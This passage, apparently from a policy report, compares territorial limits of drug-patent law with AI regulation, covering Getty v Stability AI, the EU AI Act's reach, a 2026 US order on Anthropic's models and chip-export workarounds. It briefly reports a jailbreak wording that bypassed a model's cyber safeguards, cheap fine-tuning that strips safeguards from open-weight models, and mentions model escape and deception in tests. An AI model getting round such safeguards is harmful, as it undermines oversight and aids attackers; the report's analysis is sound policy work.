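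These limits don't apply at the trade commission, according to *Sec. 271(g) Infringement*, a guide by the law firm Klarquist. A patent owner could therefore win there after losing in court. Cotropia warned that this difference could produce inconsistent judgments and might violate TRIPS.

A ban on AI products made with unsafe training would raise the same problem. A foreign developer might train a model without the required checks, use its outputs to train a smaller model, and build a medical product on the smaller one. The importing country would have to specify how many steps back its ban reached.

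### Drugs seized on their way to other countries

In December 2008, Dutch customs officers at Amsterdam's airport stopped 570 kilograms of losartan, a blood pressure drug. The Indian company Dr. Reddy's had made it and was shipping it to Brazil. Losartan was patented in the Netherlands but not in India or Brazil. Customs held the shipment for 36 days before it went back to India. Dutch officers stopped 17 shipments of medicines in 2008, nearly all from India. Another seizure involved an HIV drug that an international health fund had bought for Nigeria.

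EU rules let customs hold goods suspected of infringing a patent, including goods that were only passing through. Some Dutch courts supported this by treating goods in transit as if they had been made in the Netherlands. A Dutch patent could then block trade in a drug between two countries where it was legal.

India and Brazil opened WTO complaints in May 2010, arguing that EU seizures of medicines in transit violated freedom of transit. In 2011 India and the EU reached an understanding that customs should not hold medicines merely because they crossed EU territory, and India did not take the case to a panel. That December, in a case about imitation shavers and phones, the EU's top court rejected the fiction that goods in transit were made in the country they were passing through. It held that rights owners needed evidence that the goods were meant for sale in the EU. The Commission issued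 guidelines on medicines in 2012.

The Netherlands could seize copied drugs on their way from India to Brazil because they passed through its airport, though it had no stake in whether Brazilians took them. India and Brazil had accepted that a country could keep copies out of its own market, but not that it could stop their trade with each other. A country with many data centres or internet cables could similarly try to block foreign AI models that only passed through its networks. The countries sending and receiving the models would also object that it was interfering with their trade.

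### Testing before a patent expires

In 1983 the American generic maker Bolar wanted to sell a copy of Dalmane, a sleeping pill, as soon as Roche's patent on the active ingredient expired in January 1984. Roche sued after Bolar bought five kilograms of the ingredient from a foreign manufacturer and began the tests the FDA required.

In April 1984 the Federal Circuit ruled for Roche in *Roche v. Bolar*, holding that testing a patented drug for business reasons was infringement even if the company sold nothing until the patent expired. Bolar argued that approval could take more than two years, so a ban on early testing would in effect prolong every drug patent, but the court left that problem to Congress.

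The ruling gave generic makers a reason to move testing abroad. A company could run its tests in a country where the drug had no patent, or where the law allowed such testing, and send the results to the FDA. It would pay for foreign laboratories but could start selling up to two years earlier.

Congress changed the law five months later, too soon for anyone to see how much testing would have moved abroad. The Hatch-Waxman Act allowed companies to make and use a patented drug for tests "reasonably related" to an application for approval, and it let generic makers rely on proof of equivalence. In exchange, inventors could get up to five more years of patent protection to make up for time lost in their own trials and reviews.

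The EU followed with a 2004 law requiring its members to allow such tests. In 2014 Britain widened its exemption to cover trials of new drugs, partly because companies said the risk of a lawsuit was driving trials abroad. A WTO panel had already ruled in 2000 on a European complaint about Canada, which let generic makers test a patented drug and, during the last six months of the patent, stockpile it. The panel allowed the testing but not the stockpiling.

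### Making protected drugs for export

Europe later loosened its rules on manufacturing as well. A supplementary protection certificate extends the protection of a patented medicine in the EU by up to five and a half years, to make up for time lost before approval. Protection often ended sooner in other countries. A European generic maker couldn't supply those countries from its own factories until the certificate expired, while an Indian or Korean one could. European firms also couldn't stockpile copies to sell when the certificate expired, so the first copies on the EU market often came from abroad.

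In 2018 the European Commission proposed a waiver to let firms make drugs for export while certificates still protected them. It estimated that European firms were missing at least €1 billion a year in export sales, and that the waiver could create up to 25,000 jobs over ten years. The EU adopted the waiver in 2019 and also let firms stockpile drugs for the EU market during the last six months of a certificate. The stockpiling provision resembled the Canadian rule that Europe had successfully challenged at the WTO, but certificates go beyond the 20 years of protection that TRIPS requires.

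The companies that invent drugs opposed the proposal. EFPIA, their European trade association, argued in a position paper that bringing a treatment to patients takes 12 to 15 years, and that the certificate is the last protection to expire for over half of innovative products. The final law set conditions to keep exported drugs from returning to the EU market. A manufacturer must notify the patent office and the certificate's owner, label the packs for export and inform its suppliers.

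The best evidence on how the waiver has worked comes from the generic industry. Medicines for Europe's *Review of the SPC Manufacturing Waiver* (2026) collects four surveys of the trade association's member companies since the waiver came into general use in July 2022. The last column is calculated from its figures:

| Survey | Products companies made in the EU under the waiver | Products they decided not to make in the EU | Share made in the EU |
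|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25 | 24 | 51% |
| 2024 | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| 2025 | 21 | 6 | 78% |
| 2026 | 59 | 12 | 83% |
| Total | 141 | 52 | 73% |

One company said it had decided to build or expand three European factories, investing €600 million and creating 300 jobs. Others moved production back to the EU.

Medicines for Europe nevertheless considers the waiver a disappointment. Some companies faced legal threats or lawsuits after notifying a certificate's owner, and others kept production abroad to avoid that risk. National courts have disagreed about what a notification must contain and whether firms may export to a country where the drug is still protected. Six months is also too short to build up stock, since even the association of companies that invent drugs says making an active ingredient takes at least 12 months.

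The association wants looser rules, but its survey results are more favourable to the waiver than its conclusion is. The share of products made in the EU rose between the first survey and the last, though different companies may have answered each time. The association also notes that imports of biosimilars (copies of drugs made with living cells) have grown by 12% a year since 2020. That growth began before most companies could use the waiver, so it is weak evidence that the waiver failed. The EU's review, due in 2024, had not taken place by June 2026, so nobody has officially checked the Commission's forecast.

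In both cases, the jurisdiction that imposed the restriction loosened it to bring work home, and patent owners lost little. Bolar's tests took no sales from Roche while the patent lasted. The waiver lets European firms compete for export sales that foreign copiers could already make. Under the earlier test for restricting alone, the leakage rate for those exports was close to 1, so Europe lost production under the ban and inventors gained almost nothing.

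A government might loosen a rule on AI training for the same reason, especially if that would bring the work back under its inspectors. But in the drug cases the step that moved did not itself harm the patent owner, who cared about sales. If the training itself is dangerous, for example because the model might escape its developer's control, allowing it at home brings that danger into the country. Loosening would then make sense only if nearly all the training was already happening abroad and the government's inspectors could make it safer.

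### Research results obtained abroad

A drug company can also do research abroad and bring back only what it learns. Housey Pharmaceuticals held American patents on a method of finding substances that activate or block a chosen protein. Scientists produce a line of cells that makes more of the protein than the original line, then apply a substance to both. If the two lines respond differently, that indicates the substance affects the protein.

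Bayer asked an American court in 2001 to declare that it wasn't infringing the patents, and Housey countersued. Housey argued that the law on products "made by" a patented process covered both of the following:

- research data that Bayer brought into the United States after using the method abroad
- any drug that Bayer sold in the United States after identifying it with the method

In *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003), the Federal Circuit rejected both arguments. The court took "made" to mean "manufactured", and nobody seriously disputed that information is not manufactured. It added that information is hard to control at a border, and that on Housey's reading a person who knew the result might infringe just by entering the country. The argument about the drug failed because Bayer would have used the method to choose the drug and another process to make it. The court decided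 the case without a trial, so it never found whether Bayer had used the method.

A number of drug and biotechnology firms were already doing discovery work offshore and importing the results. In *Federal Circuit Holds that Importing Data is Not Patent Infringement*, the lawyers Featherstone and Goldstein (2003) wrote that this was "no secret". They called the ruling a setback for the American drug discovery industry but did not estimate how much work had moved.

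Later rulings extended the distinction between things and information:

- **Software sent abroad:** In 1972 the US Supreme Court let a company ship the parts of a patented shrimp-cleaning machine to foreign customers, who could assemble them in under an hour. Congress closed that route in 1984 by restricting the supply of components. But in 2007 the Supreme Court held that Microsoft had not supplied components when it sent a master copy of Windows abroad and foreign manufacturers installed copies made from it.
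- **Digital models sent home:** An American maker of dental braces sent scans of patients' teeth to Pakistan, where staff designed digital models of the teeth and sent them back for 3D printing. The trade commission tried to block the files. In 2015 the Federal Circuit held that the commission's power covers only material things.
- **Testing:** A patented way of checking batches of a blood thinner does not "make" the drug, the court held the same year. According to the law firm Foley, the law applies only if the patented process synthesised the product.

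A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, so a developer that used a patented training method abroad and sent the model home over the internet would have a strong, though not certain, defence under these rulings. In 2007 a trial court in California held that an electronic product catalogue compiled abroad could count as a product, because the patented process had created the catalogue itself. A model is arguably closer to that catalogue than to Housey's research data, since training produces the thing the developer sells.

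A safety law does not have to use the word "made" or cover only physical goods. But a country that relied on customs to enforce the law would have the same trouble as the trade commission.

### Getty Images and Stability AI

In 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, accusing it of copying millions of Getty photographs without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. British copyright law applies to copying done in Britain, and Stability said the training had taken place elsewhere.

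Stability tried to have the training claim thrown out before trial. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judge found strong support for Stability's account but let the claim continue because the evidence had gaps and some of the company's staff and contractors worked in Britain. Getty abandoned the claim shortly before closing arguments in June 2025. When the judge formally dismissed it that December, she ordered the record to show that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on it (High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)).

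The law lecturer McDonagh (2026) concludes in *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* that companies can avoid British copyright law by training their models outside Britain. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but the outcome of Getty's case depended on what Getty could prove. The court didn't decide, for instance, what would happen if engineers in London had directed copying on foreign servers.

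Getty's other copyright claim was about importing. British law has a counterpart to the American rule on patented processes, under which an imported article can be an "infringing copy" if making it in Britain would have broken copyright. Getty argued that this applied to Stable Diffusion's weights, or trained parameters, according to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The judge decided two points in November 2025:

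1. An "article" can be intangible, so the import rule can apply to a downloaded model.
2. An infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. Experts for both sides agreed that the weights did not store Getty's pictures, so the claim failed.

On the first point, British law reaches further than the American rulings, which covered only physical goods. On the second, the British ruling is closer to *Housey*. Stable Diffusion was not a "copy" of the pictures used to train it, just as Bayer's drug would not have been "made by" the research method that found it. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* summarizes the court's view that using infringing copies to create something does not make the result an infringing copy.

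The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, calling it novel and important. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, Britain could reach foreign training through the import rule, at least when developers offer the weights for download in Britain. Customers who only use a model online receive its answers, not its weights, so a win might not cover that use.

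Getty did win in part on trademarks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with marks resembling a Getty watermark. The judge found three infringing examples and held Stability responsible for them, not the users who typed the requests. The location of the training didn't matter because the images appeared in Britain. EU law may develop the same way. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's top court suggested that Google could be liable if its Gemini model's answers infringed copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

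Rules on outputs would catch only some dangers. A watermark is visible in the image, but a model trained without safety checks may give ordinary answers for months before anything goes wrong.

The legal blog TechnoLlama suggests that Britain could solve the problem by loosening its copyright law, so that developers would train their models in Britain and copyright owners could sue them there. This resembles the drug exemptions, but the owners would gain little from being able to sue if the looser law made most training legal.

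### The EU's condition on foreign training

The EU AI Act takes a different approach. Article 53 requires a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting copyright owners' choices to opt out of having their works used for training. Recital 106, part of the act's introduction, extends this duty to all such developers "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no developer should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards.

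Under this rule, training in another country would not have been a sufficient defense for Stability against a European regulator. The duty applies because the developer sells in the EU, so the regulator does not need to show that any copying happened there.

But recitals explain a law and do not create duties on their own. The binding text of Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that it is an open question whether that law covers training done outside the EU. A developer could argue that EU copyright law doesn't govern copying in Virginia, so its policy can ignore such copying. The EU could reply that this would make the recital pointless, and that Article 53 regulates the developer's policy, not the copying. The EU has the better argument about what the legislators intended, but a court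 might still hesitate to use a recital to extend copyright law abroad.

Yew and colleagues also describe a way around the AI Act that works like Bayer's importing of research results. A company could run an AI system outside the EU and have a person there use its output to decide, for example, whom to hire in France. Only the person's decision would enter the EU, so the company could argue that nobody had used the AI's output there. Under another recital, the act should cover output intended for use in the EU, to prevent this kind of circumvention. Yew and colleagues present the workaround as a prediction and note that there is little evidence yet of companies avoiding the act in such ways.

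A company that moves its computers out of a territory may still be bound by that territory's law if the people affected remain there. When users sued Google under an Illinois law on face data, Google argued that it had processed the data on servers outside Illinois. The court let the case continue because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

Governments could also challenge each other's laws on AI training through "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS, in which a country claims that another's law deprives it of benefits it expected, even though the law breaks no rule. *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose* (Kilic, 2026) warns that countries could use these complaints against copyright exceptions for AI training, including American fair use. WTO members have repeatedly frozen such complaints since 1995, and the freeze was up for renewal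 in March 2026. Even without the freeze, the complaints would have little force while the WTO's Appellate Body cannot hear appeals.

### A rule that follows the model

Suppose a country requires outside inspectors to check a model at set points during training. A developer trains a model abroad without the checks and offers it to the country's residents over the internet. Whether the rule reaches that developer depends on how the country writes it. The following comparison is original:

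| What the rule forbids | Does it reach this developer? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the country without the checks | No | Getty's abandoned claim |
| Importing physical goods made by unchecked training | No, because the model arrives as data | *Housey* and the dental files |
| Supplying a model that contains forbidden material | Only if the finished model contains it | Getty's import claim |
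| Supplying a model that gives harmful answers | Yes, once someone finds the answers | Getty's trademark claim |
| Offering any model trained without the checks, wherever that happened | Yes, if the country can detect the breach and block sales | Recital 106 |

Only the last version covers the training itself. It still would not stop the developer from training the model and selling it elsewhere, just as an American exclusion order didn't stop Akzo from spinning fibre in the Netherlands.

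It would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator usually can't tell from a finished model whether inspectors were present during training. The American rule on proof in process-patent cases suggests a partial remedy. Housey said it had asked Bayer which methods it used and got no answer, and it wanted the court to presume that Bayer had used the patented one. An AI regulator could similarly be allowed to treat a model as unchecked unless its developer proved otherwise.

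This would work best if the proof came from someone other than the developer, such as a foreign inspector the regulator trusted. A developer that supplied its own records could invent them, as Ranbaxy did.

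## What AI restrictions have done so far

The oldest large restriction on AI, the American limit on chip exports to China, dates from October 2022. The record of AI restrictions therefore covers about four years, compared with about 150 for drug patents, and most AI rules written for safety are under two years old. Over those four years, Chinese developers have found several ways around the chip limits, but there is no well-documented case of a frontier developer leaving a country because of a safety rule. Other governments have been much more willing to address the same subjects as the EU's rules than to adopt its binding duties.

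### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied wherever the person was and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

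Anthropic received the US government's letter suspending foreigners' access at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

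Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

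Anthropic disputed the danger. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order withheld an ability that foreigners could already get by downloading a model, so the leakage rate for that ability was close to 1. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and officials may have worried less about these flaws than about what else a bypass might allow.

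The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the grounds as a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The law firm points out that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export.

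Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the related argument that it is hard to say Anthropic has released the technology to a Fable user, who sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The problem resembles the one in *Housey*, except that here the information was leaving the country. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers.

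The government withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted organisations to receive Mythos 5, and allowed foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic to use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter referred to "significant progress" in the talks. On 30 June he withdrew the rest of the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days.

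Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In his public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic says it had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. Neither side has said which change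 was decisive.

Politics makes the case harder to interpret. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

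But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). That suggests officials were worried about more than one company. The restriction also spread to a rival without any new law.

### What moved because of the order

The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, so we can't learn from it whether a limit on training would cause training to move abroad. It does show how other governments and rival developers react when the United States restricts a leading company.

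Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Proell, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner proposing that the EU explore the "strategic establishment" of Anthropic in Europe, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not say how the move would work. Anthropic did not immediately reply, and Washington lifted the order two days after Reuters reported the letter. A member of Germany's Social Democratic Party had made a similar proposal during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, according to DW.

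In Lancieri and colleagues' model, a host country attracts firms by relaxing its rules. Proell instead offered protection from a government that could switch off a product without warning. The EU already had stricter AI legislation than the United States, so a company that accepted his offer would have faced more rules, but predictable ones.

The European Commission said measures like the order should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026)). Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to depend less on it. Earlier that month, the Commission had already proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, so the order strengthened an existing policy.

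Foreign developers used the gap to advertise. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order, promising access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted a model as free from "the risk of export controls".

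The order cannot have caused the companies to develop these models, because training and preparing a model takes far longer than a day or two. At most it brought releases forward and gave the companies a selling point. A longer order might have led customers to switch suppliers permanently. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, write that none of this was a coincidence, which may be true of the timing of the announcements. They also expect a lasting loss of trust in American suppliers, but they offer no measurement of it.

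A longer order might also have prompted researchers to move. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff in the leading laboratories are foreign-born. The order would have affected fewer people, because it did not cover citizens or permanent residents. The rest could not have used the models they were helping to build, and some would presumably have looked for work elsewhere. The 26 June letter removed that problem for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

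### Threats to leave, and what companies did

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Later that year the company announced an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The threat may still have influenced lawmakers, who had not yet settled the text.

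Other companies have held back products or refused to sign, and then stayed:

| Company and rule | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Italian data protection law, 2023 | Blocked users in Italy after an order from the regulator | Restored access after about four weeks, with new privacy notices and an age check |
| Meta and EU regulation, 2024 | Withheld a model that handles images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation | Kept its other products in the EU |
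| Meta and the EU code of practice, 2025 | Refused to sign | Remained bound by the AI Act itself |
| Anthropic and the American order, 2026 | Switched off two models worldwide | Restored them after agreeing to conditions |

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives the best numbers on products held back. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to their US release. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

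The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially as it applied to training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and accounted for a disproportionate share of the delayed and withheld releases. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, so GovAI attributes the difference between them to the EU's stricter enforcement and slower guidance.

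European customers usually lost little. Britain never had to wait for the model then ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the website version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European programmers could use the model through Anthropic's developer service from the start. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed a public release in Britain or the EU.

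GovAI inferred the causes from public sources, and a company that delays a product has reason to blame the regulator. The study also covers only models that American companies released somewhere, so it would miss a model that a company never built because of a rule. Even so, it suggests that when a developer dislikes the conditions for selling in a market, it withholds the product there for a while and keeps its laboratory where it is.

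### Why frontier developers stay

One reason is that the rules have been mild. Most require companies to publish documents, test models or report incidents, which costs far less than moving thousands of people and their computers. No government has yet imposed a long ban on training, which would give a frontier developer its strongest reason to leave.

Another is that the home government could stop a company from leaving. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US president could do this without new legislation:

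1. Advanced chips are subject to export controls, so moving them out of the country requires permission even if the owner stays the same.
2. An emergency powers law lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners, which a move abroad would almost certainly require.
3. A company that left its chips behind would have to buy new ones, and the government could press chipmakers that depend on American technology not to sell to it.
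4. The company would also lose American banks and investors, and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

This is a prediction by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and no company has tested it. The June order fits the prediction in one respect, since the administration was willing to use export powers in a way it never had before. The argument is weaker for a company that moves gradually, because it could open each new data centre and research team abroad without ever having to announce a departure. A Biden administration rule would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

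Smaller companies have moved, including Manus, a start-up that builds AI assistants on other companies' models. It shifted its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, which made it easier to deal with American investors and suppliers. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal. Manus was not a frontier developer and did not leave because of a safety rule, but the case shows that a firm with few computers of its own can relocate quickly, and that China's government may also object when one does.

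### Chip controls and the ways around them

American chip controls restrict the follower instead of the leader's own developers. The United States has changed them several times:

| Date | American rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits exports of the most powerful AI chips to China | Nvidia designs a slower chip, the H800, to stay within the limit |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to the H800 | Nvidia designs another, the H20 |
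| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia lobbies, and the government relents within months |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow the stronger H200 | Beijing discourages Chinese developers from buying it |

DeepSeek benefited from the first of these gaps. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s that it could buy legally before the rule tightened. DeepSeek's success is therefore poor evidence of how a developer would do without American chips.

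**Smuggling.** The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*) between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide where they were going. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be some 5,300 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The total number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

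**Rented computing.** A Chinese developer can also offshore a step by using American chips that never enter China. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding data for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to train the model there and carry the trained model home.

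American law has trouble with rented chips, as it did with Fable 5, because the department has long held that remote access is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the department power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks that power now. If the department was right about Fable 5, it arguably could have controlled rented chips all along.

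Chinese-made chips have helped less so far. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while using Huawei's to run finished models. According to the forecast Anthropic cites, Huawei's total output of computing power is also a small fraction of Nvidia's. Later reports describe Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips, so Huawei's early difficulties may not last.

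Beijing restricted its own developers when it discouraged them from buying H200 chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most powerful AI above all else, because a country doing that would not refuse a better chip. But the policy is equally consistent with a longer race, in which the government accepts slower progress on models now to give Chinese chipmakers more customers.

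### Whether the chip controls backfired

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls may have sped up the loss of the American lead by forcing China to build cheaper, open models. They point out that the gap narrowed over three years of tightening controls. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers who care about price and can switch models easily, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

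Gomes argues more broadly that restricting access moves auditable activity to places where nobody can audit it. Gomes cites other researchers who predict that buyers will first smuggle chips, rent them or use ones the rules do not cover, and later learn to get more from large numbers of weaker chips. The evidence for the first stage is good.

The controls may still have made a difference. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI, cited by Gomes, estimates that about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance is in the United States and about 15% is in China. American companies also invest far more, so the controls cannot explain the whole gap.

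The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. The gap in model quality could have narrowed because the controls pushed Chinese developers to become efficient, or despite the controls, because American developers published methods and offered models that others could copy. Chinese companies had also bought many chips before each rule took effect. Calculating a leakage rate for chips would require estimating how many China would have bought without the rules, which is largely guesswork.

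### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Every provider of such a model in the EU must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess dangers, test the model against attack and report serious incidents. Almost all the companies subject to these extra duties are based outside the EU.

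The EU helped these companies by writing a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs and follows the code can more simply show that it obeys the Act. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed, along with European companies such as Mistral. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the original signers.

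Most American frontier developers therefore accepted the EU's conditions to sell there, as Bradford's theory predicts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reviews two opposing views on whether they also follow those conditions elsewhere. On one view, developers can easily limit compliance to the EU, because they can train one model for everyone and give Europeans more documentation, which costs little compared with training. The EU's privacy law was different because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored their data, and then had no reason to keep laxer ones for other markets.

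The opposite view is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company that signs has in practice accepted them worldwide. In Siegmann and Anderljung's formula, *D* is small for documents and large for changes made in training.

The second view is probably right about the safety chapter, but it may overstate the EU's influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks for managing extreme risks by mid-2024, before the code existed. The code may have kept them from dropping those frameworks, but that effect would be hard to detect.

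Enforcement of the EU AI Act is too recent to judge. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The postponed duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Earlier European actions against AI products relied on other laws. Italy used data protection law against ChatGPT in 2023, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of xAI's chatbot Grok under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

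The Act is also hard to apply to models after their developers publish the weights. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards for less than $0.20 by training it further on as few as ten examples. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who changes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, which depends largely on how much computing power it used. A person can therefore remove a model's safeguards with a small change and not take on those duties.

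### California, New York and Illinois

Without a federal law, American states have written their own. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

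The developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company to the state, normally every three months. The summaries give officials some information about dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, which a market-access condition would usually miss. However, a company does not have to report deceptive behavior by a model as an incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

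New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to California's law. Her office described it as building on California's framework. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in May 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

California's AI safety rule is the clearest case so far of one jurisdiction's rule spreading to other legislatures. Conditions were unusually good because the states share a language, a legal tradition and a group of campaigners. Developers also already had to comply in California, so a similar rule in New York added little to their costs. But according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, out of concern that they would discourage development.

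OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence about whether AI restrictions drive companies away, because the law mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of plans they already had. Moving also would not have exempted them from the law if they kept serving customers in California.

The laws also define their terms differently. The 2026 mapping cites a comparison that found no direct counterparts in the EU Act to California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident." A company that operates in both places has to classify the same event under two sets of definitions. Neither law requires companies to report near misses, in which something went wrong without causing harm.

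### China's rules

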